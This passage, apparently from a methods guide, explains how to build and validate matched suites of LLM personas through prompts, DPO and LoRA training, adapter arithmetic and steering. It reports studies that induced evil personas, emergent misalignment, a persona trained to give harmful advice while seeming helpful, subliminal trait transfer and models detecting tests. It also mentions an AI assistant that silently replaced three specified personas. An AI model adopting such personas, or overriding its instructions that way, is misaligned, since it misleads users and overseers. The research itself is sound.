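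The method also worked on Qwen3-Next 80B and GPT-OSS 120B, though GPT-OSS was the most resistant. It worked with other characters too, and a single example based on the murderous Terminator of the first film gave GPT-4.1 an evil identity in about 44% of answers. But even 90 examples about German cities, Israeli dishes or bird names had essentially no effect on persona, although fine-tuning on the same material had changed it. Berczi and colleagues suspect that examples in a prompt have to point to a character the model already knows well from pretraining. "A fairly disagreeable assistant" is a much vaguer character than Hitler, so a builder should make the trait visible in every answer instead of relying on hints.

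Another of their experiments shows why the format of the examples matters. The researchers put facts about Hitler inside start and end tags and mixed them with ordinary AI answers that had no tags. The model answered as Hitler almost every time when the test question had tags, and stayed closer to its usual behavior when it didn't. Tagging the ordinary answers instead reversed the result. The same thing could happen by accident in a suite. If the examples are short questions in plain text and the test is a long multiple-choice form, the model may show the persona only in the first format.

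It is unclear how much these experiments reveal about character. A reader who tried to repeat them with 15 facts found that Llama sometimes commented on the pattern, for example by saying that the user seemed to be assembling someone's biography. The researchers replied that they had seen the same thing and that personas induced this way are "largely role-play". In *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning*, Afonin, Andriianov and colleagues also found that narrow examples led to misaligned answers on unrelated questions in four model families. They explain this as a conflict between staying safe and following the context. Consistent with this, they got fewer misaligned answers when they told models to put safety first, and more when they told them to put the context first. An instruction about how closely to follow the examples can therefore change the results, so every member of the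 suite should have the same one.

### Pretrained models and chat models

A pretrained model has no settled assistant character, so the examples have to establish both that someone is answering questions and what that person is like. Persona examples are best compared with plain examples rather than with no examples, because a model given none may continue a question with more questions.

A chat model already has its own personality as an assistant. *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* (2024) tested nine models, including pretrained and chat versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, and reports that alignment training significantly affects personality. Examples have to override the chat model's existing personality, so a disagreeable persona may need more examples than an agreeable one.

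The difficulty also depends on how thoroughly training has established the existing persona. Berczi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the Hitler facts, then put ordinary AI answers in its prompt to bring the assistant back. These examples recovered 68% of the lost alignment when the model had been fine-tuned for two passes through the training data, but only 14% after five passes. A heavily trained assistant may likewise keep much of its usual character whatever examples a builder supplies.

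A pretrained model is better for studying which behaviours a model associates with a trait before assistant training. A chat model is more relevant for predicting how a product with a different persona would behave, and it is also more likely to follow the test's instructions.

### Persona instructions

A system prompt describes the character instead of showing its answers. *The Artificial Personality Model* (2026) sets out three forms researchers have used. The simplest is one line, such as "you are extroverted". The second is a list of related adjectives. For the third, a language model uses those adjectives to write a short portrait of a person with the trait.

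Lists of adjectives are easy to match, because each trait has words for both ends. *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (Fitz, Romero and colleagues, 2025) uses 104 pairs of opposites, such as "extravagant" and "thrifty" for low and high conscientiousness. The prompt tells the model to respond in a way that matches a description, then lists the adjectives for one end of a trait. The list for low conscientiousness includes "extremely messy, extremely irresponsible, extremely lazy", and every other adjective also follows "extremely". High and low prompts have the same structure, and on a 300-item questionnaire they reliably moved the models' scores towards 5 and 1 on a five-point scale.

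They also wrote a medium prompt, which describes the model as neither high nor low on the trait. This prompt is a weak control because it moved scores towards 3, and chat models don't start at 3. Asking for medium agreeableness raised Llama 4's score on a test of truthfulness by 9.2 points. The control in *Persona Cartography* had a similar weakness, since its constitution included an instruction not to vary on any trait. A better control prompt would not mention personality and might instead give the date, the language and the general purpose of the conversation.

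Circular descriptions can also undermine the persona check. Li and colleagues point out that many prompts take phrases such as "You are the life of the party" from the same questionnaires that researchers later use to measure the persona. That phrase also makes little sense for a model, since models don't go to parties. Describing how the character talks to users would be more relevant and overlap less with the questionnaire.

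### Seventeen characters on one build

*Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (Brennan and Cheong, 2026) describes a working suite made with prompts alone. Its seventeen characters, drawn from film, television, philosophy and music, share the same model, tools, memory settings and chat interface. Only the written description of each character differs. The researchers gave each character fifteen standard prompts on subjects such as problem solving, emotional support and ethical judgement.

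All the characters answered factual questions correctly, but some answers were more complete. When the researchers asked whether 0.1 + 0.2 equals 0.3, only a character described as an advanced physics student added that the answer differs in floating-point arithmetic, the approximate way that computers store decimals. The others discussed this only after a follow-up question about the programming language JavaScript. The persona changed what the model mentioned, even though every character had access to the same knowledge. The physics student would therefore look more capable on a test that gives credit for extra detail, but not on one that scores only correctness.

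Advice followed a similar pattern. The researchers compared the advice of a sceptical character and a warm, earnest one about a friend's weak novel and a colleague who takes credit for the user's work. The characters sounded very different, but both gave eight of the fourteen pieces of advice the researchers identified. Four came only from the sceptic, including keeping evidence before complaining to a manager, and two came only from the earnest character. The sceptic's additions suit its description, so the persona affected the substance of the advice as well as the style, though less than the difference in voice would suggest.

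These observations come from a single run of each prompt, so some of the differences could be due to chance. The fifteen prompts also formed one continuous conversation, in which the characters increasingly recognised that someone was testing them. The sceptical character remarked on this most, so awareness of the test may vary with the persona. Brennan and Cheong have since begun to repeat each prompt several times in a fresh session, and other builders should do this from the start.

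### Keeping style out of the answer

A talkative character who replies to a multiple-choice question with a joke and an anecdote may not state a choice. A program that looks for a single letter will then mark the answer as wrong or missing, so a difference in style will look like a difference in judgement.

One remedy is to tell the model to apply the trait silently, with a sentence such as "Let this character guide your decision, but reply only with the letter of your choice." The control member needs the same sentence to keep the format equal. This instruction may weaken the persona, since the model no longer writes anything in character before choosing. The builder should run the persona check with the sentence in place. If the persona fails the check, the builder can't learn anything about the trait from finding no difference in the choices.

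Alternatively, the model can answer freely and a second model can extract the choice, as Handa and colleagues did. They also limited replies in their few-shot tests to 100 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). A limit that short could cut off a long-winded character before it answers, so the builder should check how many of each member's replies are cut off.

Brennan and Cheong's second suite consists of six research assistants that search an archive of about 6,900 documents. One part of each persona description sets the character's voice, and another specifies what to look for and what to ignore. The researchers had first planned to use characters with different temperaments, but realised that a legal scholar and a Socratic questioner would probably run almost the same searches. To find out which part of the description causes a difference in behaviour, a builder of a trait suite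 can keep the voice constant and vary only the priorities, or the reverse.

### When prompts are enough

Prompts are the right choice for a first trial, for comparing many personas, and for closed models that researchers can't train. They are also the natural choice when the product being studied will get its persona from a system prompt.

Prompts and examples are less suitable for characters that a model tends not to adopt. In *Are Economists Always More Introverted?*, Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens (2025) gave personas to five open models and had them answer questionnaires, write essays and social media posts, and hold conversations. The models had trouble maintaining the socially undesirable traits of being unconscientious, antagonistic or neurotic. Some models are less likely to adopt personas in general. *Personascope* (Berczi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 identified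 itself as the villain Voldemort far less often than GPT-4.1 did under the same system prompt, though it usually didn't refuse outright.

Prompts can also set traits that they never mention. Reusens and colleagues scored how much a model's apparent traits varied across its answers, from 0 for perfectly consistent to 1 for random. For Qwen2.5 32B, Big Five traits scored 0.25 when the prompt specified them and 0.15 when it specified only an occupation. The other four models showed the same pattern. A likely explanation is that a model told to be a nurse follows the stereotype and is consistently kind and careful, while a model told to be antagonistic keeps returning to its polite default. Giving an occupation to only one member of a suite would therefore change its traits too.

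Examples also take up space in the context window. At about 60 tokens each, twenty examples add 1,200 tokens to every test question, or 600,000 over a 500-question test. A 50-token system prompt adds only 25,000 over the same test. The difference matters most for small models with short context windows and for tasks that already involve long documents.

Small changes in wording can matter more than the persona. Fitz and colleagues warn that their results rest on a single prompt template and that minor rewording can cause large swings in performance. In *Personascope*, the bare prompt "You are Lord Voldemort" changed GPT-4.1's values about a third as much as prompts that also told it to stay in character. If only some of the suite's prompts include that instruction, the comparison no longer isolates the effect of persona.

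Builders also need to confirm that each member received the intended prompt. When Brennan and Cheong moved their archive assistants to a new development environment, three of the six personas were replaced by ones the researchers had not specified, apparently written by an AI assistant in that environment. Saving the full prompt with every answer would reveal such a substitution.

Researchers disagree about how prompted personas compare with trained ones. Li and colleagues found that training produced stronger traits than prompting on two personality questionnaires, but in *Personascope*, a two-sentence system prompt made GPT-4.1 adopt its persona at least as fully as fine-tuning did. One commenter doubted the *Personascope* result, citing research in which trained personas withstood adversarial prompts much better than prompted ones, and wondered whether larger models are better at following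 system prompts. A prompted suite on a large model may be adequate for single questions from cooperative users. Researchers studying how a character behaves when users try to talk it out of its role should also test a trained version.

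## Building the suite by training on synthetic data

A trained member can stay in character without any persona text in its prompt. Training takes thousands of example replies, so builders usually have another language model write them as *synthetic data*. How builders make this data largely determines how well the members match.

### The Open Character Training recipe

Maiya and colleagues published the first open recipe for this kind of training. They used it to train each of eleven personas into the chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B. Eight personas are defined mainly by their manner: sarcastic, humorous, remorseful, nonchalant, impulsive, sycophantic, mathematical and poetic. The other three are defined by their values. The loving persona cares about all living beings, the flourishing persona puts the good of humanity first, and the misaligned persona gives harmful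 advice while appearing helpful.

Each persona starts as a constitution of about ten handwritten statements. For example, the humorous persona's constitution includes a statement that it is willing to tease users gently. Maiya and colleagues revised the wording after testing early models. Builders who do this should revise only in response to persona checks, because rewriting a constitution until the agreeable model concedes more in negotiations would decide the result in advance.

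The first training stage is *distillation*, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher. The teacher, GLM 4.5 Air, receives the constitution in its system prompt and answers questions in character. The student, Llama, answers the same questions with no persona instructions. If a user wants help with a complaint to a landlord, a teacher with a sarcastic persona might write a draft full of jokes, while Llama writes an ordinary one. The teacher's draft becomes the chosen reply and Llama's the rejected one. The training data leaves out the teacher's system prompt, so the student learns to answer in character without being told to.

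Maiya and colleagues found that the teacher adopted personas more readily when the prompt gave it a name and described it as a new AI system. They also wrote the first words of its private reasoning, so that it began by considering how to express its traits. They told it not to mention those traits to the user. Without this instruction, some replies might have opened with "As a sarcastic assistant", and the student would have learned to announce its persona.

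The questions come from LIMA, an existing training dataset, and from new lists written for each constitution. The researchers wrote several questions for every statement in a constitution, then used Llama 3.3 70B to expand the lists. These added questions made training much more efficient, but they also mean the sarcastic and loving models trained on different subjects. The builder of a matched suite should pool the questions written for all the personas and train every model on the whole pool.

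### What the loss rewards

Distillation uses the DPO loss from the first section with two additions. Written out, the training minimises

loss = −log σ(β·m) − 0.1·log π(c) + k·D

m = log(π(c) / π₀(c)) − log(π(r) / π₀(r))

As before, c is the chosen reply, r the rejected one, π the model under training and π₀ the frozen starting model. The margin m measures how much more strongly π favours c over r than π₀ does.

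The DPO term, −log σ(β·m), falls as the margin m grows. At first, the model being trained is identical to the starting model, so m is 0 and the term is 0.69. Maiya and colleagues set β to 0.1, so at a margin of 10 the term is still 0.31 and training continues to increase the margin. If β were 1, the term at that margin would be 0.00005 and training would barely increase the margin further. A small β therefore lets a persona move further from the starting model.

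The likelihood term, −0.1·log π(c), rewards the model for raising the chosen reply's own probability. The DPO term does not guarantee this, because the margin also grows if both replies become less probable and the rejected one falls faster. The model would then learn to avoid plain answers without necessarily learning to write good sarcastic ones. The last term, which Maiya and colleagues added to keep training stable, penalizes the model for moving away from the starting model. D measures how far its predictions for each token have moved, and k sets the size of the penalty.

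They trained LoRA adapters of rank 64, meaning that the smaller dimension of the matrices A and B is 64. They set α to 128, which by convention gives the adapter a scale s of α divided by the rank, or 2. Each training step used 32 examples, and each persona's distillation data averaged about 6 million tokens. The paper gives the learning rate as 5⁻⁵, probably a slip for 5 × 10⁻⁵. The printed value is more than six times higher, so it's worth checking the released code before repeating the work.

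### Training on the model's own reflections

In the second stage, the distilled model writes its own training text. Maiya and colleagues gave it ten prompts, such as requests for a diary entry or a letter to an earlier version of itself, and collected 1,000 replies to each. One of these 10,000 *self-reflections* was a biography in which the nonchalant Llama claimed that its name was short for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI".

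The model also held 2,000 conversations with itself, each ten turns long. Shorter conversations tended to be less creative, and longer ones tended to become too esoteric to follow. After every turn, the researchers swapped the user and assistant roles so that the model always wrote as the assistant. In half the conversations it could discuss anything, and in the other half the researchers prompted it to reflect on itself. They then ran one pass of supervised fine-tuning on all 12,000 texts, about 8 million tokens, and merged the adapters from the two stages into one.

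This stage is meant to fill in what the constitution leaves out. Ten statements about being relaxed may not cover how a relaxed assistant regards its own future, but a diary entry might. The researchers suspect that such details explain why models trained in both stages held their personas better than models trained with distillation alone, but they have not tested this explanation.

This stage gives the builder less control over a matched suite, because each member writes its own training text. The poetic member may write twice as much as the nonchalant one. An agreeable member may write that it never argues with users, which would make a later test of whether it argues circular. The stage can also have a pipeline effect. In a large set of adapters trained on Qwen3.5-4B, it added a change common to every adapter. This shared change made up 15% of each adapter's squared norm (a measure of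 its size) and turned advice to the user into first-person talk in character. The stage added little trait content, and what it added was less opposed between high and low members than in the first stage.

A builder who mainly wants a clean contrast between two poles could therefore stop after distillation. The second stage is worth keeping if the personas have to withstand pressure from users, as long as the control model goes through it too.

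### Three ways to make a preference pair

In Maiya and colleagues' pairs, the chosen and rejected replies differ in persona, but they also come from different models: GLM writes the chosen reply and Llama the rejected one. GLM's replies may be longer, use more headings or contain more facts. DPO rewards whatever distinguishes the chosen reply from the rejected one, so the student learns to write more like GLM as well as to be sarcastic.

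Two later projects changed how the pairs are made. The table applies all three methods to an agreeable and a disagreeable member.

| Method | Agreeable member learns to prefer | Disagreeable member learns to prefer | What else can differ within a pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher against student | The teacher's agreeable reply over the student's plain one | The teacher's disagreeable reply over the student's plain one | Everything that separates the teacher's writing from the student's |
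| Reversed answers | An agreeable answer over a disagreeable one | The same disagreeable answer over the same agreeable one | Anything that tends to go with the trait, such as length |
| Teacher against teacher | An agreeable reply by the teacher over another reply by the teacher | A disagreeable reply by the teacher over another reply by the teacher | Less, because one model wrote both |

Liu and colleagues trained a Thinking member and a Feeling member on 12,159 pairs of answers. The pairs came from the English data of Machine Mindset, an earlier project on MBTI personas, which contains a Thinking answer and a Feeling answer to each question. The Thinking member learned to prefer the Thinking answer in every pair, and the Feeling member learned the reverse. Because both saw exactly the same text, neither could gain knowledge or vocabulary from material the other lacked.

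The mathematics shows how close the match is. If m is the margin in favour of the Thinking answer, the losses are

Thinking member: −log σ(β·m)

Feeling member: −log σ(−β·m)

At the start of training, when m is 0, the slopes of these losses are −β/2 and +β/2, so the first update pushes the two members equally in opposite directions. Features common to both answers, such as the subject or the general tone of the dataset, largely cancel out in m. The symmetry fades during training because the members diverge and respond differently to the same pair.

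Reversal doesn't help with features that correlate with the trait. Suppose the Feeling answers average 80 words and the Thinking answers 50. The Feeling member learns to write more and the Thinking member learns to write less, so reversal widens the gap. Before training, a builder should compare the two sets of answers on length, format and accuracy, and rewrite or drop the pairs that differ most.

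Liu and colleagues compared their suite members with the unmodified models and had no trained control. An easy way to make one from reversible pairs is to toss a coin for each pair to decide which answer the control should be trained to prefer. The effects of training towards Thinking and Feeling would roughly cancel out, but the control would still train on the same text for the same number of steps.

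In *Persona Cartography*, the teacher wrote both the chosen and the rejected replies, so its habits of length and layout appear in both and have less effect on the margin. The researchers first tried the original arrangement, with rejected replies from Llama. Using the teacher for both changed the trait more cleanly, reduced unwanted changes in other traits, and made the adapters for high and low poles more likely to move the trait in opposite directions. Along the main directions in which the adapters' weights differed, the high and low adapters for each trait lay on opposite sides of the starting model only if the teacher had written both replies.

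The choice of teacher seems to matter less than using the same one throughout. Replacing GLM 4.5 Air with DeepSeek-V3.2 produced adapters that behaved essentially the same. A simple constitution worked better than ones tailored closely to each trait. It describes the assistant as high on one trait, not low on it, and not varying on the other four.

The recipe depends on the starting model understanding the data. When the researchers tried it on a model trained only on text from before 1930, it failed until they rewrote the constitution, questions and teacher instructions in the language of the period. For example, a question about missing deadlines at work became one about failing to meet time limits in one's employment. Even then, only some of the adapters clearly worked.

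### Other kinds of training text

A teacher model prompted to write as an agreeable person may produce a stereotype. BIG5-CHAT, described in the previous section, tries to avoid this by using a generator trained on people's Facebook posts. But people on social media talk about their jobs, families and weekends, so an assistant trained on text in their style may claim to have a human life. A builder would need to check the training data for such claims and remove them equally from the high and low sets.

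Training on synthetic documents requires no example replies. Maiya and colleagues cite Wang and others (2025), who changed an assistant's apparent beliefs by training it on documents that implied AI assistants held those beliefs. A builder could generate news stories, manuals and reviews that describe the assistant as agreeable, then a second set that describes it as disagreeable but is otherwise as similar as possible.

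This would be a stricter test of whether character drives behaviour, because the member is never trained on an agreeable reply that it could copy. It would also keep differences in reply length out of the training data. The documents would still need the same screening for circularity as a constitution.

### What has to be equal across members

Whichever kind of text the builder uses, the members should differ only in its persona content.

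| What to keep equal | What can leak in if it differs |
|---|---|
| Questions | Practice on particular subjects. A member trained mostly on relationship problems may get worse at technical ones |
| Teacher, including its sampling settings | The teacher's knowledge, layout and willingness to help |
| Length and format of replies | Wordiness, which affects both the judges and the training itself |
| Number of examples and steps | The strength of the persona, and the amount of damage to other abilities |
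| Stopping rule | Extra training for whichever persona is slower to learn |
| Random seeds | Chance differences in the order of examples and the adapter's initial values |

Even when the same teacher writes every member's data, it may produce the agreeable replies but refuse to write some of the disagreeable ones, which would train the disagreeable member to refuse. The builder should search both sets of replies for refusals, then remove the affected questions from every member's data.

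In DPO, a talkative persona may reach a low loss after a smaller change in how it writes, and so stop learning sooner than a terse one. The log-probability of a reply is a sum over its tokens, so a long reply can build up a large margin from small changes to each token's log-probability. Ignoring the rejected reply, a 200-token reply reaches a margin of 10 if the log-probability of each token rises by 0.05, while a 40-token reply needs a rise of 0.25 per token.

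Liu and colleagues trained with 32 pairs per step, so one pass through their data took about 380 steps. After the first pass, they averaged the loss over windows of 100 steps and stopped when two windows had failed to improve on the best average by 5%. Their stopping rule didn't use questionnaire or test scores, so it could not favour a particular finding. But it can still train one member of a suite for hundreds of steps more than another. It is simpler to fix the number of steps in advance and save copies of the adapter along the way, in case one persona turns out much stronger than the other.

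They used a β of 1.0, ten times that of Maiya and colleagues, and a lower learning rate of 0.00001. Both choices keep the members closer to the starting model, which probably makes capabilities easier to preserve but personas weaker. Results from the two recipes are therefore hard to compare directly, even where the personas sound alike.

It is best to train the high, low and control members with the same seed, then repeat the whole set with a new seed. Members of a set then start with the same adapter values and, if they use the same questions, see them in the same order. This should reduce the chance variation in the differences between members.

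### Subliminal learning

Screening the text cannot catch everything. Maiya and colleagues cite *subliminal learning*, a 2025 finding by Cloud and other researchers that a student model can take on its teacher's traits from text that seems unrelated to them, provided both models derive from the same pretrained model. For example, if an agreeable version of Llama wrote thousands of plain programming exercises with no friendly words in them, another copy of Llama trained on those exercises could become more agreeable.

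A simplified calculation shows how this is possible. Let θ be the weights of the shared starting model and θ + δ the teacher's weights, where δ is the small change that gave the teacher its persona. Let J describe how the model's output on some text responds to small changes in the weights. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about Jδ. One training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights by

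Δθ = η·JᵀJδ

where η is the learning rate. To see whether this takes the student towards the teacher, multiply it by δ:

δ·Δθ = η·‖Jδ‖²

This can't be negative. Unless the persona made no difference to the teacher's output on that text, imitating the teacher moves the student's weights slightly towards the teacher's, whatever the text is about. If the student comes from a different pretrained model, no such δ connects the two, and imitating the teacher moves the student's weights in an unrelated direction.

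In the Open Character Training recipe, the distillation teacher is GLM and the students are Llama, Qwen and Gemma, so hidden transfer is unlikely at that stage. The students still pick up habits that are visible in the text. In the second stage, each model trains on its own writing, so the teacher and student are the same model. Maiya and colleagues cite the hidden transfer finding as one reason for this design, since the trait that might transfer is the one they want.

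One member's traits can transfer to another through training data. For example, a builder might use the finished agreeable member to write the control member's replies, or a set of "neutral" exercises for all members. Deleting every apology and compliment from that text may not keep agreeableness out. Neutral data should come from the unmodified starting model or an unrelated one.

### Scaling, inverting and combining adapters

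Once the adapters exist, a builder can make further members by arithmetic, without more training. If ΔW₁ and ΔW₂ are the weight changes from two adapters, the new weights are

W′ = W + s₁·ΔW₁ + s₂·ΔW₂

Suppose one weight in the starting model is 0.50, the agreeable adapter adds 0.04 to it and the anxious adapter subtracts 0.02. In a member with the agreeable adapter at scale 1 and the anxious adapter at scale 0.5, that weight is 0.50 + 0.04 − 0.01 = 0.53. The same sum applies to every weight the adapters cover. A scale of 1 means the adapter as trained, with its built-in factor already included in ΔW.

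An adapter stores two thin matrices, B and A, and ΔW is proportional to their product BA. To invert an adapter, a builder must change the sign of only one matrix, because multiplying both by −1 leaves the product unchanged. Adding two adapters' matrices separately does not give the sum of their weight changes, because (B₁ + B₂)(A₁ + A₂) also contains the unwanted products B₁A₂ and B₂A₁.

An earlier version of the idea, *Personality Vector* (2025), subtracts the original model's weights from those of a version fine-tuned on one trait, then adds a scaled copy of the difference to another model. *Persona Cartography* tested the arithmetic with adapters on six models. In most cases, increasing an adapter's scale moved its trait further in the same direction. Multiplying either of Gemma's neuroticism adapters, high or low, by −1 had a similar effect on its frustration to applying the other.

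Combining adapters worked best for the traits they were meant to change. On Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers combined an adapter that lowers conscientiousness with one that raises extraversion. The resulting model's conscientiousness score was close to the score with the first adapter alone, and its extraversion score was close to the score with the second alone. The effects on openness, agreeableness and neuroticism were harder to predict.

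Combining adapters also has a limit. The researchers applied five adapters to Llama at once, one per trait, at random scales, and tested the results on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Performance was unlikely to suffer when the five scales added up to less than about 2 and much more likely to suffer above that, though it also depended on which adapters they used. Five adapters at 0.4 each would reach the limit, as would two at full strength. The limit appeared to be higher for larger models.

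Scaling is the most useful operation for a matched suite. Applying one adapter at scales of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 gives three models that come from the same training run and differ only in the adapter's strength. If wrongful apologies rise steadily across the three, chance differences between training runs cannot explain the increase. The control adapter should be tested at the same scales, since its effects may also grow.

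Inverting a high-agreeableness adapter gives a low-agreeableness member without another training run, but it also inverts the pipeline effect. In the apology example from the design section, the pipeline added 11 points to the starting model's rate of 20%, and the trait added 3, which puts the high member at 34%. If effects scale evenly, the inverted adapter gives 20 − 11 − 3 = 6%. The gap is 28 points, of which 22 come from the pipeline. A separately trained low member would share the pipeline effect with the high member, so the effect would mostly cancel out. Inverted adapters are therefore useful for checking that a trait has a consistent direction in the weights, but the main comparison needs a separately trained low member.

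A suite member that combines two adapters at full strength includes the pipeline effect twice, so the right comparison is the control adapter at a scale of 2, not 1.

Scales are also an imprecise way to set the amount of a trait. In *Fusian*, Chen and Pan (2026) set target scores for Qwen3-14B on an MBTI questionnaire, such as 78% on one pole. Scaling a personality vector missed the target by 11.4 percentage points on average. The correlation between target and measured scores was 0.84 for Thinking and Feeling, but slightly negative for Intuition.

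Chen and Pan's own method saves an adapter after every training step, keeps a selection that ranges from weak to strong, and trains a small network to mix them. It reduced the average error to 6.8 points, but the comparison favors this method because they used the same questionnaire to train the network and to evaluate it. Picking the saved adapter with the nearest score missed by 10.2 points, which is slightly better than scaling and doesn't require a mixing network. With any of these methods, the builder has to measure the trait at each setting, since a scale of 0.5, for example, does not make the model half as agreeable.

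### Prompting, training and steering on the same traits

Handa and colleagues compared steering against prompts and trained adapters, using the same five traits and the same scoring. They studied Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, but tried steering only on Gemma. The prompted versions used the few-shot format described in the previous section.

The researchers trained adapters with rank 64 and α of 16 for two passes through the data. Their dataset had both high-trait and low-trait answers, but they trained the adapters to imitate only the high-trait ones. Only steering used both. Their results therefore show how well the methods raise each trait, but not how well they lower it.

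To steer Gemma, they first recorded its internal activity, h, on the high-trait and low-trait answers. The steering vector is the difference between the averages:

v = mean(h for high-trait answers) − mean(h for low-trait answers)

They scaled v to length 1 and added a multiple of it to the activity at one layer while the model wrote. They tried layers 5, 10, 15 and 20 and searched for the best multiple at each. Layer 15 worked best for every trait except agreeableness, which did better at layer 10. The chosen multiples ranged from 100 for agreeableness to 250 for conscientiousness.

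The next table shows how much each method raised a classifier's 0-to-1 score for the intended trait. The last column shows the average change in MMLU accuracy across the five personas.

| Model and method | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism | Openness | Conscientiousness | MMLU, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, prompt | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.24 | 0.81 | −7 |
| Gemma, adapter | 0.78 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.21 | 0.78 | −7 |
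| Gemma, steering | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.29 | −26 |
| Llama, prompt | 0.94 | 0.32 | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.83 | −2 |
| Llama, adapter | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.84 | −1 |

Handa and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that training gives the strongest personas but reduces capability more than prompting does. The adapters' advantage comes entirely from agreeableness, and on the other four traits prompting did slightly better on average in both models. Prompts and adapters also lowered MMLU scores by almost the same amount, though Gemma's results varied more with adapters, from a 1-point gain for conscientiousness to a 15-point loss for neuroticism.

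On GAIA, a test of general assistant skills, Gemma gained about 8 points with prompts and lost about 6 with adapters. This is the better evidence that training hurts performance, but the test had only 53 questions, so 8 points is about four questions. MMLU had 350 questions, so chance alone could produce a difference of around 7 points between two scores. The researchers ran each test once.

The gains in openness were small, probably because the models were already open. To increase the gain from steering, Handa and colleagues kept only the clearest examples and added a direction that separates openness from conscientiousness, but the gain was still only 0.10.

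Steering did the most damage. The agreeable version of Gemma lost 45 points on MMLU and the conscientious one lost 43. On BBQ, a test of social bias, agreeableness and neuroticism both shifted the score by exactly −29.7. Such different traits are unlikely to affect bias identically, so the steering may have disrupted the model's answers in general. Other forms of steering could work better. *The Steerable Self* compares several on small Llama models and finds that adding a vector to the activations gives the most consistent changes in both directions, raising trait scores by about 25% at the best layer.

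The trait scores also somewhat overstate how well all three methods work, because the test questions come from the same dataset as the prompt examples, the training replies and the steering vectors. They show that a persona appears in single replies to familiar kinds of questions, but not whether it would last through a conversation.

On this evidence, prompts would be enough for a suite that raises extraversion or neuroticism, while agreeableness is worth training. In a suite that covers all three traits, every member should be trained, even where a prompt would be enough. If the agreeable member were trained and the extraverted one prompted, a difference between them could come from either the method or the trait.

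## Checking that each persona took hold, and equalising its strength

A member may lack the persona its builder intended, or have it much more strongly than the other members have theirs. If an agreeable member accepts no more poor offers than the control does, agreeableness may have no effect on negotiation, or the training may have failed to make the member agreeable. A persona check can distinguish between these explanations, though the checks that are easiest to run also give the weakest evidence.

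### Questionnaires

The quickest check is to give each model a personality questionnaire. In the Big Five Inventory, the model rates its agreement with 44 statements from 1 to 5. The Short Dark Triad has 27 statements about manipulativeness, narcissism and callousness. MBTI items typically offer a choice between two preferences, such as deciding with the head or with the heart. In TRAIT, the test from *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?*, the model reads about a situation and chooses a response. An item might describe a friend cancelling dinner for the third time, then offer a choice of forgiving and cold replies.

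Models tend to agree with statements regardless of their content. Krishna, Chadalavada and Jo (2026), in *Same Voice, Different Lab*, give this bias as one reason to avoid human questionnaires. Reversed items partly correct for it. Suppose a model answers 4 to every item on a 1–5 scale. On "is considerate to others", this counts as 4 for agreeableness, but on "tends to find fault with others", it counts as 6 − 4 = 2. With equal numbers of regular and reversed items, the model gets a neutral score of 3.

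Agreement bias can differ between members of a persona suite, because an agreeable member may simply agree with more statements. A builder can detect this in the raw answers. A member that has become more agreeable should agree more with ordinary items and less with reversed ones. If it agrees more with both, it has mostly become more willing to say yes.

Questionnaire scores also change for reasons unrelated to persona. In the PERSIST study (*Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, AAAI 2026), Tosato, Helbling and colleagues gave the Big Five Inventory and the Short Dark Triad to more than two dozen models with between 1 billion and over 600 billion parameters, collecting over 2 million answers. They put the questions in 250 random orders and wrote 100 paraphrases of each. They also varied the persona, whether the model reasoned before answering, and whether it could see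 its earlier answers.

Even models with more than 400 billion parameters varied in their answers to the same question, with a standard deviation above 0.3 on the five-point scale. Smaller models varied more. Reasoning before answering made the answers less consistent, as did a persona based on schizophrenia. A Buddhist monk persona made them more consistent. The researchers also rewrote the items to suit language models, changing "Is depressed, blue" to "Focuses on negative aspects", for example, but the answers varied about as much.

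These figures describe single questions. A trait score averages eight to ten of them, so if the errors were independent, a standard deviation of 0.3 per question would shrink to about 0.1 for a nine-item trait. They may not be independent, because an early answer can influence later ones. Asking each question in a fresh conversation removes this influence and any effect of question order. It should also suit the small models that most suites use, because in the PERSIST study, models with fewer than 50 billion parameters became much less consistent when they could see their earlier answers. Wording can still affect the answers, so every member should get the same set of paraphrases.

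More seriously, a model can change how it describes itself without changing much else. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared the questionnaire answers of 12 chat models with their behaviour. In one task, the model chose how many cards to turn over, with a reward for good cards and a penalty for bad ones. In another, it answered a moral dilemma, then saw the same dilemma with a user's conflicting opinion. Other tasks measured social bias and whether the model's confidence matched its accuracy. Only about 24% of the associations between traits and behaviours were statistically significant. Of these, 52% went in the direction that research on people predicts, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

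The researchers then gave the models personas through prompts. An agreeable persona greatly raised self-reported agreeableness but had little consistent effect on how often the models gave in to the user. A persona with strong self-regulation raised self-reported self-regulation but had no clear effect on risk-taking.

The models in a suite don't need to follow human patterns, since traits might go together differently in a language model. The persona experiment is more troubling, although it tested only two behaviours and used prompts instead of training. It suggests that a questionnaire can confirm that a model has registered its persona description, but not that the description affects its behaviour. Models that fail the questionnaire probably need more work, and the rest still need a test of their behaviour.

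### Judges

A better check is to ask every member the same ordinary questions and have a second model, the judge, score each reply for the trait without being told which member wrote it. The questions should differ from those in the training data and from those in the later behaviour tests.

Judge models from different companies can give very similar scores. In *PERSONA*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had three of them score the same replies from 0 to 100. For the replies with the strongest inventive persona, the average score was 96.1 from GPT-4.1-mini, 95.5 from Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 96.8 from Gemini 2.5 Pro. The choice of judge therefore makes little difference to the scores, but all three could make the same mistake, such as treating exclamation marks as a sign of extraversion.

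To calibrate a judge, the builder can ask several people to rate perhaps a hundred replies, including some from the control member, and compare their ratings with the judge's. The sample should cover the whole range of the trait. If people see a clear difference between a warm reply and a gushing one but the judge gives both the maximum score, its scores can't help equalise the strength of the members that wrote them. The judge should also score shortened versions of some replies, to show whether length alone raises the scores. When a judge compares two replies, their order can affect the verdict, so Maiya and colleagues kept only the verdicts that stayed the same when they swapped the replies.

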